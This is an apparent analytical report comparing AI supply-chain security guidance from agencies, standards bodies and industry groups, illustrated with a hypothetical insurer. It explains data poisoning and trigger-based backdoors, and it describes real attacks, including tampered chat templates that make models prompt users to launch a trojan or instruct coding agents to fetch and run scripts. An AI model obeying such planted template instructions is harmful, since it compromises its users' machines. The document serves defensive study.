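# Security guidance for AI and data supply chains: what the documents recommend, where they overlap and where they conflict

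## What an AI supply chain contains and how it is attacked

An AI supply chain includes all the data, models, software, hardware and services that go into an AI system, whether they come from outside or in-house, and the organisations that provide them. Most organisations that use AI make only a small part of this themselves. They download a model that someone else trained and run it on rented computers, with code that other people maintain. An attacker who cannot break into such an organisation directly can attack one of its suppliers or impersonate one.

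Cyber security agencies, standards bodies and industry groups have published advice on AI supply chain security since 2021. They divide the chain in different ways, though the differences are mostly in classification. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued one of the broader documents in October 2025 and revised it with seven partner agencies in March 2026. The guidance covers data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry paper, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), divides the chain into data, model, application and infrastructure. Sherman's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) distinguishes seven components within the data alone, including the model itself.

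*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's own practice, uses the programmer Russ Cox's distinction between supply chain attacks and supply chain vulnerabilities. In an attack, someone deliberately alters software before it reaches the user. In the 2020 SolarWinds hack, for example, intruders planted a trojan in the update process of widely used network software. A vulnerability is an unintentional flaw in a component that carries over into every product built on it. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library that was sometimes twelve layers down in a product's dependencies. AI systems are subject to both problems and to others specific to AI.

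### From raw data to a working system

A hypothetical insurer downloads an open-weight language model from a public hub to help with claims, and fine-tunes it on 100,000 of its own claim letters. It also trains an image classifier, which sorts photographs into categories, on a public dataset that the publisher distributes as a list of web addresses. It runs both models with open-source libraries and sends the hard cases to a hosted model, which another company runs on its own machines and the insurer reaches over the internet.

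The dataset is the collection of examples from which a model learns. For the classifier, these are labeled pictures. The published list holds only addresses, so the insurer's computers have to fetch each picture from whoever controls its address at the time of download. Someone then cleans the dataset, by hand or with another program, by removing duplicates, filling in missing fields and correcting or adding labels. Each of these steps changes the dataset, which is why Chaudhuri and colleagues want a record of every step.

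Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine how much each feature of an input counts towards the output. The training program makes a prediction for an example, compares it with the label and computes the loss, a number that measures the error. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset, usually many times. Hardly anyone writes the code for these steps from scratch. The insurer uses a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which is another component that comes from outside the company.

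Training a language model from scratch would cost far too much, so the insurer starts from an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights but often keeps the training data private. The insurer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, here the 100,000 letters. This adjusts the weights for the insurer's task while preserving most of what the model learned before. Chaudhuri and colleagues use "fine-tuning" only for methods that freeze most of the weights and update the last stages of computation, but the broader sense is more common.

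Before any of this, the developer had to package the model by writing it to files that other people's software can load. Some file formats hold only numbers, but others can also carry program code that runs when the file is loaded, which makes malicious model files possible. A language model usually comes with other files, including a chat template, which determines how a user's message becomes the text that the model processes. Other people may then reduce the precision of the weights so that the model runs on cheaper machines, and upload the result as a new model.

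All of these end up on a model hub, a website where people publish and download models and datasets. The dominant hub, Hugging Face, had 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

A hash helps the insurer check that the file on its disk is the one the developer published. It is a short value that a program computes from the file, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes. But an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it. A digital signature solves this problem. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, follows the usual procedure, in which the publisher's software computes the hash and signs it with a secret key. The insurer then recomputes the hash and uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature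 matches it.

Neither check shows whether the file was sound to begin with. If someone tampered with a dataset before its publisher signed it, the signature will still verify, as the eight-agency guidance acknowledges. Provenance, the record of where a dataset or model came from and what people did to it, is meant to cover that earlier history. In practice, even signing, the simpler measure, is used inconsistently. Hugging Face offered developers a way to sign their uploads, but Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that few used it, probably because managing the keys is a chore.

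### What differs from ordinary software

A trained model's behaviour comes from its training data, not from instructions that one programmer writes and another can read, so a person who can change the data can change the behaviour without touching a line of code. Deliberately altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves is called data poisoning. If the training data comes from web pages, the attacker does not need access to the insurer or the dataset. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that it can be enough to put the right content on a page and wait for a crawler to collect it.

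Some poisoning only makes a model perform worse. A more dangerous kind plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A claims model with a backdoor might assess most letters sensibly but recommend payment whenever a letter contains a certain odd phrase. An attacker without access to the original training data can still plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model on poisoned examples and uploading it again.

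The insurer cannot find a backdoor like this by reading the model, because the weights are a very long list of numbers and no human can work out from them what the model will do. Security analysts can take an ordinary program apart even without its source code. With a model, Chaudhuri and colleagues argue, they can only try inputs and observe the outputs, and they will only ever try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If the test set lacks the trigger phrase, the model will look healthy. Sherman concludes from this that existing practices such as access controls and encryption do little about poisoning or backdoors, though they could reduce the many risks to AI data that are ordinary data security risks.

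Faults are also harder to repair than in ordinary software. Programmers can correct ordinary code and rebuild it, often within minutes, but retraining a large model is slow and expensive. The original training may also be impossible to repeat exactly, because it tends to be a series of improvised steps that nobody recorded in one place. Datasets change through cleaning and copying without getting a new version number, and they are too big for anyone to review by eye after each change.

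A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its parent, so it can inherit the parent's faults and pass them to models that other people make from it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database listed as unsafe. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of these into 419 further models, and the database listed 43 of the 419 as unsafe too.

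Forty-three is probably too low. The researchers examined one flagged model, a text classifier with 24 descendants, and found that only four had moved to a safer file format and that scanners had never checked most of the 24. But being flagged does not prove malice. The flagged model that appeared most often in public code was one of Hugging Face's own test models. The figures also cover only unsafe files and model structures, and do not measure how often a backdoor learned from poisoned data survives fine-tuning. The insurer would find that kind of inherited flaw the hardest to notice.

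### Where an attacker can get in

Cisco (2025) lists 22 types of threat to the AI supply chain. The insurer's system, small as it is, offers at least these openings:

- The owner of a web address on the image list, or whoever takes the address over later, can serve a different picture from the one that the dataset's publisher saw.
- A labeller can attach wrong labels to pictures on purpose.
- A claimant who guesses that the insurer trains on its post can write letters with the training in mind.
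- The developer of the language model, or anyone who altered the model before the insurer downloaded it, may have trained a backdoor into it.
- An impostor can upload a lookalike model to the hub under almost the same name.
- An uploader can hide malicious code in the model file, or in the scripts and templates that come with it.
- An intruder in the hub's own systems could swap a genuine file for an altered one.
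- A thief with a library maintainer's password can publish a malicious release, which the insurer's systems may then install automatically.
- An intruder on the training machines can change the weights during training or in storage.
- A person who tampers with the test data can make a bad model pass its tests.
- A breach at the company that runs the hosted model can expose the hard cases, or change the answers that come back.

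The hub is an attractive target because so many organisations use it. In July 2026, Hugging Face confirmed that a cyberattack powered by an AI agent had hit it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*). The attack alone is not evidence that anyone altered a hosted model.

### Attacks in the wild

On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that gives programs one interface for calling hundreds of language models. The insurer might well use a similar library to reach its hosted model. The malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages, and searched the victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that the project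 ran in its release process. The attacker apparently used stolen credentials to upload the packages directly to PyPI, and the project's public source code was not altered.

Accounts differ on how long the compromised package was available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) reports that it was uploaded at 10:39 UTC and quarantined at 13:38, about three hours later. The longer figure seems safer to plan around, particularly since LiteLLM itself warned everyone who had installed the package up to 16:00. Users of the project's official container image were not affected, because that image uses fixed versions of its components rather than the latest ones.

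The second case involved a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model released in April 2026 that finds and removes personal details in text. An insurer with 100,000 claim letters is the sort of customer who would want such a model. Within weeks of the release, someone had posted the copy on Hugging Face as Open-OSS/privacy-filter, without needing a stolen password, and had pasted in OpenAI's description nearly word for word. The copy came with instructions to run a script, which on Windows downloaded a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

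The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake repository had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, HiddenLayer, the security firm that identified the fake on 7 May, thought that figure was "almost certainly artificially inflated". Outsiders therefore don't know how many people the attackers caught. A buyer who judges quality by download count is relying on a number that an attacker can fake.

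In November 2026 the security researcher behind the site Malspark searched all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. In two of them, ThreatRoundup reports, the attacker had attached a Windows trojan to the end of the model file, after the weights. Software that runs models does not read that part of the file, so the models worked normally. The attacker had also changed the chat template so that the models began every answer with a command to unpack and start the trojan. Users were infected only if they ran the command themselves, according to the Russian-language report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The templates of the other three models targeted AI coding agents that can run commands themselves, with instructions to download and execute a script.

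Five in 3.27 million is a tiny share, and a download does not necessarily mean an infection, since the first two models carried the trojan for a while before they got the template that offered to launch it. But the tool the researcher released with the findings checks for hidden programs and suspicious template text without running the model, so it cannot detect a backdoor in the weights.

All three attacks delivered conventional malware through the AI supply chain. None involved poisoned training data, and there is much less public evidence for that kind of attack. The eight-agency guidance states that adversaries are already poisoning training data, citing earlier joint reporting, and mentions 2025 research in which several organisations had fallen victim. It names no incident, so for now readers have to take the agencies' word for the claim. The lack of a named incident doesn't show that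 poisoning is rare, because a well-made backdoor is designed to be hard to notice.

### Demonstrations by researchers

Researchers have built attacks that go further than those above, under controlled conditions and without victims. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, showed that an attacker can build a harmful model from legitimate functions in deep learning frameworks. Such a model can run commands, steal data or change system files when someone loads it or uses it to make a prediction. The scanners on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub missed some of the stealthier versions. Nabeel and Starov work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, which has a commercial interest in better scanners, though they also described how to build one that looks for such abuse.

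## Who wrote the guidance and how the documents relate

The insurer would find about a dozen documents with advice on its AI supply chain. Nearly all are voluntary. Several agencies signed more than one, so when two documents agree, a reader can't easily tell whether two groups reached the same view separately or one repeated the other.

### The issuers

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, published the oldest of the documents, a report on data supply chain security (GR SAI 002), in 2021. ETSI reports of this type inform readers without setting requirements. In 2025 ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, which does set requirements. It is based on a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security that the UK government published a few months earlier. ETSI later turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223.

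Government cyber security agencies mostly publish together. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre led the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in 2023, working with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from other countries. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published an information sheet on AI data security with the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published its broader supply chain guidance alone. The March 2026 revision (the "eight-agency guidance") also carries the names of agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

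The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two finished documents in this field. SP 800-218A adds practices for AI models to the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general list of practices for software producers. AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning and gives each class a code that other documents can cite.

NIST is still working on two more documents, so a buyer who writes either into a contract is relying on text that may change. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Cyber AI Profile, is a preliminary draft that applies the agency's general framework for managing cyber risk to AI. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, defending networks with AI and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first has much to do with the supply chain. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and, according to D2P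 Magazine, planned to issue an initial public draft, not the final text, later in 2026. The second project uses "control overlays" to adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. NIST gave an update on the overlays at a workshop in January 2026, and reports that participants also asked how stable the Profile would remain over time.

Other documents deal with a single control, the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components of a piece of software. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), or SBOM for AI, extends the list to models, datasets and related facts. The cyber agencies of the G7 countries presented the concept in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Germany's BSI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) worked on the minimum elements for such a list from August 2025 to February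 2026 and published them in May 2026. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's ANSSI, credits BSI and Italy's ACN with negotiating the text and says that ANSSI expects it to be adapted as AI develops.

In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner organisations published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a baseline for all software. It replaces a US baseline from 2021, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* makes clear that the new one also applies to AI software.

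The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards consortium OASIS Open. Two of the three editors of its supply chain paper worked at Google, and the third worked at HiddenLayer, the security firm that identified the fake Privacy Filter. People from Cohere, Wiz and Microsoft led the work. These contributors know how companies build AI systems, but some of their employers sell the kind of tools the paper recommends.

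Two non-profit organisations maintain reference lists that the other documents often cite. OWASP, a community of software security specialists, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers the main risks of software built on language models. It also publishes the AI Exchange, a longer online guide. MITRE, a US research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

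| Document | Issuer and date | Written for | Covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supply chain report (GR SAI 002) | ETSI, 2021 | Standards writers and AI developers | Sources and integrity of training data | Informative report |
| Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | UK agency with CISA and others, 2023 | Providers of AI systems | Design, development, deployment and operation | Voluntary |
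| SP 800-218A | NIST, 2024 | Producers and buyers of AI models and systems | Secure development of generative AI and other large models | Final, voluntary |
| AI 100-2 | NIST, 2024, new edition 2025 | People who build, test or run AI | Classes of attack and mitigation | Voluntary taxonomy |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP, November 2024 (the "2025" edition) | Developers and security staff | Main risks of language model software | Community list |
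| ATLAS | MITRE, rolling updates | Security analysts | Attack techniques | Reference catalogue |
| AI cyber security code and TS 104 223 | UK government and ETSI, 2025 | Developers, system operators and data managers | Baseline requirements over the lifecycle | Voluntary; now also EN 304 223 |
| AI data security sheet | NSA, CISA, FBI, Australian Cyber Security Centre, New Zealand and UK agencies, May 2025 | Users of AI, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and critical infrastructure | Data for training and running AI | Advisory |
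| CoSAI paper | Coalition for Secure AI, June 2025 | Executives, security staff, AI engineers | Data, models, applications, infrastructure | Industry advice, version 1.0 |
| Eight-agency guidance | Australian Cyber Security Centre, October 2025; with seven partners, March 2026 | Organisations that build or deploy AI | The whole chain, including outside services | Advisory |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST, December 2025 | Organisations that manage cyber risk | AI security, AI in defence, AI in attacks | Preliminary draft |
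| Control overlays for AI | NIST | Users of the SP 800-53 catalogue | Security controls for AI systems | In development in January 2026 |
| G7 minimum elements | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, May 2026 | Public and private organisations | Contents of an AIBOM | Voluntary, likely to change |
| 2026 SBOM minimum elements | CISA and 17 partners, July 2026 | Organisations that develop, buy or run software | Contents of an SBOM | Creates no legal duty |

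Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the voluntary G7 elements could help companies meet parallel duties in the EU AI Act. Those duties will be binding once they take effect.

### Where the downloaded model belongs

The insurer's downloaded language model is classified differently in each scheme. The eight agencies divide the supply chain into six components: data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, although infrastructure and hardware share a heading. The language model belongs under models, the 100,000 claim letters under data, and the library that loads the model under software.

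The hosted model to which the insurer sends its hard cases counts as a third-party service, and it could have a backdoor like any other model. But a reader who consults only the section on third-party services will find advice on vendor assessments and contracts, and nothing on model poisoning.

The Coalition for Secure AI's paper covers four dimensions (data, model, application and infrastructure) twice, once for generating a model and once for integrating and using it. The insurer does both. The language model it downloads is a pre-trained input to the first stage, because the insurer fine-tunes it. The fine-tuned version belongs to the second stage once the insurer has connected it to its claims software. An insurer that sees itself only as a user of AI might skip the first half of the paper and miss the advice on checking a pre-trained model before training it further.

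The AI data security sheet is organised by the six lifecycle stages in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: plan and design, collect and process data, build and use the model, verify and validate, deploy and use, and operate and monitor. Because the sheet is about data, it does not cover downloaded models separately. It treats them as products of someone else's training data, which the developer should be able to vouch for. The agencies assign data supply chain risks to all six stages, not just "build and use", where a downloaded model most obviously belongs. The stages are therefore more useful for planning when to check things than for finding out what to check.

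The G7 elements come in seven clusters. According to TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*, one holds metadata about the list itself, and the other six cover the AI system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it needs, its security and its performance indicators. The clusters are headings for a record rather than types of risk. The language model would get an entry under models, but the facts the insurer cares about would be in three other clusters: training data under datasets, protective measures under security, and measured performance under performance indicators.

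So a firm cannot use one scheme as a checklist for another. Suppose an intruder alters the language model's weights before the insurer downloads it. The eight agencies treat this as model poisoning. The coalition lists it as weight tampering, among the threats to training. The data security sheet touches on it only in a line about protecting training pipelines from people who tamper with datasets or model parameters. A G7-style list would not include it as a threat, though a careful buyer might notice that the file no longer matches its entry in the list. A firm that compares the tables of contents could easily conclude that the documents disagree about this attack, when the main difference is how they classify it.

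### How much of the agreement is inherited

The documents cite one another heavily. The eight-agency guidance refers readers to the UK-led guidelines for wider advice on development, to the AI data security sheet for data management, and to OWASP's Top 10 for language models. The AI data security sheet cites ETSI's 2021 report, the UK-led guidelines, NIST's attack taxonomy and OWASP's AI Exchange. It also builds on an earlier NSA-led guide to deploying AI systems.

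For example, both sets of agencies recommend tracking provenance. The AI data security sheet bases its advice to trace where data came from on three references: ETSI's report, the UK-led guidelines and a long academic survey of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. The eight-agency guidance also recommends provenance and refers readers to the sheet for data security in general. Because some of these documents draw on others, a firm that finds the same advice in all four official documents may be counting some of it more than once.

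The NSA and the Australian, New Zealand and UK agencies signed both the sheet and the eight-agency guidance, so agreement between the two documents is not fully independent. The other four agencies, from Canada, Singapore, South Korea and Japan, signed only the guidance.

Factual claims repeated from one document to another need more care than repeated advice, which does little harm if it is good. For example, the eight agencies write that joint reporting "confirmed" the poisoning of training data. They appear to mean the AI data security sheet, and if so, "confirmed" is too strong. The sheet describes poisoning as something malicious actors do and calls two methods viable threats, but it names no incident. Its figures on the cost and reach of poisoning come from a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues, who studied how an attacker could do it.

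Unlike the other links, those to NIST and MITRE connect the guidance to a shared vocabulary. The eight agencies name seven risks to data and models and give a NIST code for six of them. The seventh, low-quality or biased data, has no code because it is not an attack. Two of the six, malicious code in saved models and malware hidden in weights, match only part of a NIST category. The agencies give no codes under the headings on software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services, where they mostly recommend the same measures as for any other system. The guidance makes one general reference to MITRE ATLAS, citing its category for AI supply chain compromise.

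The change log in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists four new sections from the March 2026 revision, to which seven partner agencies contributed. The new sections cover assessing the integrity of the supply chain, revising the organisation's risk management to include AI, quarantining and testing outside data before use, and testing how a model performs. The log also lists clearer explanations of several existing points, such as trusted sources and security tools, and more links to the partners' own publications. The section on integrity shows one sign of a particular partner's involvement, a reference to a Canadian publication with a similar approach.

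The log covers only significant changes, and it lists none to the descriptions of risks or to the advice on infrastructure, hardware and outside services. It describes the structure as largely unchanged. It does not credit any addition to a particular agency, so outsiders cannot tell how closely each partner examined the text. The eight names are good evidence that eight governments find the advice acceptable, but much weaker evidence that eight teams studied the matter and reached the same conclusions.

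The CoSAI paper is probably more independent than the agencies' documents. Company engineers wrote it, and its review of earlier frameworks covers only industry and non-profit work. Like the agencies, it recommends provenance records and signatures for datasets and models, and this agreement is somewhat stronger evidence for those controls than agreement among the agencies. A test of whether the controls stop attacks would be better evidence, but neither group ran one.

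### Extending software security or writing new controls

The documents differ more openly on method. One view is that AI is software, so organizations should extend the controls that software teams already use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA reasoned in 2023 that SBOMs should list AI models and their dependencies, including data, because AI is software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group starts from the same premise, and its elements add to the general SBOM elements for an AI system rather than replace them.

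Google takes a similar position in *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), which argues that AI development resembles ordinary software development and that existing security measures should therefore adapt readily. One such measure is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for proving how a piece of software was built and from what. The paper also warns that security measures fail when developers cannot or will not use them, and gives GPG encryption keys, which are awkward to use, as an example. This is a practical reason to extend existing measures to AI, since developers are more likely to adopt measures that resemble ones they already know.

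But Chuvakin wants teams to adapt their software risk models before applying them to AI. He points to poorly versioned data, opaque models and improvised training, and concludes that provenance matters even more for AI than for other software. His reasoning is that if nobody can inspect the finished product, people have to rely more on the record of how it was made.

The Coalition for Secure AI starts with how AI supply chains differ from those of traditional software. It says traditional security measures are not enough on their own and that AI supply chains need specialised approaches. A conventional attacker has to find a particular piece of code or place in memory, but poisoning training data may not take much technical skill. A security team that looks only for tampered programs would miss poisoned data.

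The two camps are closer in practice than this suggests. The coalition also recommends SBOMs and SLSA, plans to work on a version of SLSA for model development, and advises security staff to fit AI-specific concerns into the frameworks they already have. Two of its editors came from the company that argues for extension. Even its more specialised proposals adapt existing security methods. It wants developers to protect the record of mixture weights, the settings that decide how much of the training data comes from each source. This applies a tamper-proof log to a setting that ordinary software does not have. It also proposes recording which system functions a model's software normally calls to detect unusual calls later, which is how many intrusion detectors work.

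People still disagree about whether checks on files and records are enough when the fault lies in learned behaviour. An SBOM can show which dataset the developer declares, but neither it nor a signature can reveal a backdoor that the developer unknowingly trained into the model. Supporters of extension can reply that the publicly documented attacks have mostly used ordinary malware, which ordinary controls address. That is a fair argument about where the insurer should start, but it does not establish how common backdoors are.

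NIST has consistently extended its existing documents to cover AI. SP 800-218A adds to its software framework, the Cyber AI Profile to its cyber risk framework, and the overlays to its control catalogue. Organisations therefore don't need a separate programme for AI, but each new document depends on an older one that may change. The baseline for the G7 elements has already changed. When the elements came out in May 2026, it had seven data fields. Two months later it had 17, including component hashes and digital signatures, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. An insurer that adopts the G7 list now has to work out what it adds to the new baseline.

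### What earlier comparisons found

Several groups have already compared AI security frameworks. A short section of the Coalition for Secure AI's paper compares Google's Secure AI Framework, ATLAS and Microsoft's AI Security Bug Bar (a classification of AI security flaws), and includes a sentence on OWASP's AI Exchange. The coalition concludes that these deal mainly with threats to models already in use and pay too little attention to flaws that enter during development, especially through missing provenance, missing cryptographic checks and pre-trained models from untrusted sources.

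The coalition does not explain how it chose or judged the frameworks. The section refers readers to further material, but the reference is an unfilled placeholder left over from drafting. The section also leaves out the UK-led guidelines and ETSI's report on data supply chains, which was already four years old. The coalition's finding may be right about the frameworks it covers, but it does not show that nobody had written about the subject.

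*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) is far more systematic and has less to do with supply chains. Five researchers went line by line through NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK privacy regulator's AI data protection toolkit, and ALTAI, the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They looked for recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written, including ones too vague to follow safely. Four industry experts then checked the results, and the final list has 136 concerns.

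The team rated the probability of each concern from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and combined the two into a risk score. It then calculated how much of each document's total score came from each type of cause. Processes defined in too little detail accounted for about a third of ALTAI's total. The team also reported that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of risks unaddressed, but this is a share of the risks the team itself identified, not of all the risks that AI systems face.

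The researchers agreed closely in their ratings, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. They counted 0.8 as high reliability and dropped concerns on which they could not reach a consensus. Another trained team would therefore be likely to find many of the same problems, but this agreement does not show that the problems lead to breaches. The percentages are also reported to two decimal places, which is more precise than ratings on a five-point scale can support.

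The researchers acknowledge that the UK toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security guidance, but say that organisations use them that way. For the insurer, this means only that following a general AI governance framework is no substitute for following a security document. The AI data security sheet takes its six stages from NIST's framework but adds its own security measures to each, so the audit's criticisms do not apply to it.

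The most recent comparison, from November 2026, concerns language models that customers use as a hosted service. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, checked seven groups of frameworks and laws against six security goals:

- keeping the model secret
- keeping users' data private
- making the model behave as intended
- delivering the service that the customer pays for
- keeping it available at the expected cost
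- accountability for what it produces

The seven groups include OWASP's Top 10, ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with its profile for generative AI, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. A framework "covers" a goal if it lists concrete threats or requirements for that goal, and "partly" covers it if it addresses the goal only through general governance or a neighbouring category. OWASP's list fully covers the first three goals and the cost goal. It only partly covers the goal of delivering the promised service, because its supply chain entry deals with malicious files but not with a provider that quietly runs a different model. Zhou and colleagues found this gap in all seven groups.

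They cite the clause or category behind most of their ratings, so a reader who disagrees can check the source. This is an advantage over the coalition's review. A second researcher re-coded a quarter of the 120 academic studies in the same paper, but the description of the method mentions no such check for the frameworks, so the choice between "covers" and "partly covers" may depend a good deal on who did the rating.

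Similar work on ordinary software shows how detailed a comparison must be to be useful. *Software Security Mapping Framework* (Lee, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's national science agency and Google, breaks official requirements down into 131 refined requirements and more than 400 practical steps. It reports that earlier efforts usually matched two frameworks at a time and were too general for engineers to act on. It also describes weaknesses in documents that the AI guidance builds on. The Australian government's Information Security Manual, to which the eight agencies refer readers, is too abstract to put straight into practice. NIST's software framework, the basis of SP 800-218A, covers what to do but not how to do it. SLSA is detailed but covers only the integrity of the build process. An AI extension of any of these documents is likely to have the same weakness unless its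 authors fixed it.

Lee and colleagues applied their mapping to the Log4j flaw and produced a tailored checklist. This shows that a team can use the mapping, but not that the checklist would have reduced the harm to a firm that had it.

Such mappings are fairly reliable for finding out whether a document mentions a subject, but poor at showing whether it covers the subject well. The different readings of ATLAS illustrate this weakness. The coalition counts ATLAS among the frameworks that neglect the supply chain, while the eight agencies map their whole guidance to its supply chain category. Zhou and colleagues treat the same category as a partial answer to a narrower question, whether customers get the service they contracted for. All three readings are defensible because each group used the catalogue to answer a different question.

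None of the four comparisons includes the eight-agency guidance, the AI data security sheet or the G7 elements, so the insurer has to compare the advice in those documents one control at a time.

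## Listing what an AI system is made of

The insurer has to know what the parts of its claims system are before it can check or patch them. Software teams list such parts in a software bill of materials (SBOM). An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets, which are harder to describe than code, partly because other companies hold many of the facts about them.

### How an SBOM is made, shared and matched

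An SBOM is a nested list. The insurer's claims program contains the libraries that its programmers chose, those libraries contain others, and so on. A tool can generate the list from the source code before the build (the step that turns source code into a runnable program), during the build, or afterwards by analysing the finished program. The resulting lists can differ, so CISA and its partners, in their 2026 baseline, want each list to record the stage at which the tool ran.

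Nine of the baseline's 17 fields describe the list itself, including its author, date, format and digital signature. The other eight give each component's name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, file hash and hash algorithm.

An identifier is a string that a program can look up in a database. A package URL, for example, combines a package's type, name and version. Ordinary names are less reliable because people abbreviate them and two producers may use the same one.

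A supplier can deliver the list with the software, or make it available at a web address for that version, in a public repository or through an API (a way for one program to request data from another). Suppliers may restrict who sees the list, but CISA and its partners don't want the restrictions to stop authorised recipients from loading it into their own security tools.

Now suppose that someone announces a flaw in a logging library. The insurer's scanner compares the identifier in the announcement with those in all its SBOMs and reports which programs contain the library. Some of these programs will be unaffected, for instance because they never call the faulty function. Their suppliers can report this in a machine-readable advisory, using a format such as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), so that the insurer doesn't have to investigate.

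In the LiteLLM attack, an SBOM would have helped more with clean-up than with prevention. A firm with a current SBOM could have quickly checked whether it had installed a malicious version. An SBOM from the previous month would have shown an older, clean version, and a firm that relied on it would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. This supports the agencies' advice to create a new SBOM for every version or update, including builds that only bring in a newer component.

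That advice is harder to follow for software that runs on the supplier's machines, such as the insurer's hosted model. The supplier may change the software so often that a new list each time would overwhelm both supplier and customer. CISA and its partners suggest that an API could supply snapshots, but they leave open how often a customer should get one.

### How far down the list should go

The US baseline of 2021 called only for top-level dependencies, the components a program uses directly. According to CISA and its partners, this limit reflected what the tools of the time could do rather than what people needed for security decisions. The 2026 version calls for every component, including transitive dependencies, the components of components.

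The agencies want an SBOM to be complete enough that, when a flaw is reported in a library it doesn't list, a recipient such as the insurer can conclude that the software isn't affected. A top-level list doesn't allow this. The library behind Log4Shell was often several layers down, so a firm with a top-level SBOM could have found no mention of it and wrongly concluded that its software wasn't affected.

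However, the new rule is only a "should" in a document that creates no requirements. The agencies say that how to verify a list's completeness is out of scope, though they suggest using binary analysis tools or open-source repositories to look for missing components. They also argue that better tools now make full coverage feasible, but give no figures on how many components those tools find.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a lower minimum. It requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include in their technical documentation an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies. Conference slides from OSSIR (2026), a French security association, give the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover and the date of full application as 11 December 2027. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the Act with a list that falls short of the 2026 baseline, which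 seven agencies from EU countries signed. The European Commission department that helped draft the baseline states in the document that not all of its elements reflect EU law.

National agencies have added their own detail. Germany's BSI publishes a technical guideline on SBOMs, TR-03183-2, to give manufacturers an early view of the kind of requirements the Act will impose. India's CERT-In, which also signed the 2026 baseline, has technical guidelines that cover SBOMs, AIBOMs and lists of hardware components together. A supplier that sells in several markets will probably find it easiest to produce one full list and give it to everyone.

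The meaning of full coverage is less clear for a model. In the 2026 baseline, one component depends on another if it needs the other to operate. PyTorch is clearly a dependency of the insurer's classifier, which can't run without it. The language model that the insurer downloaded and fine-tuned may not be one, because the fine-tuned weights work without the original file. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's broader definition also covers a component "largely derived" from another, so a list that follows it would record the original model.

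The baseline also lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code. On a literal reading, an author could omit the weights and the training data, the two parts of an AI system where poisoning happens, and still follow the guidance. The agencies probably didn't intend this, since they count AI systems among the components an SBOM can list. But a buyer who wants weights and datasets listed should ask for them explicitly.

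### What the G7 elements add

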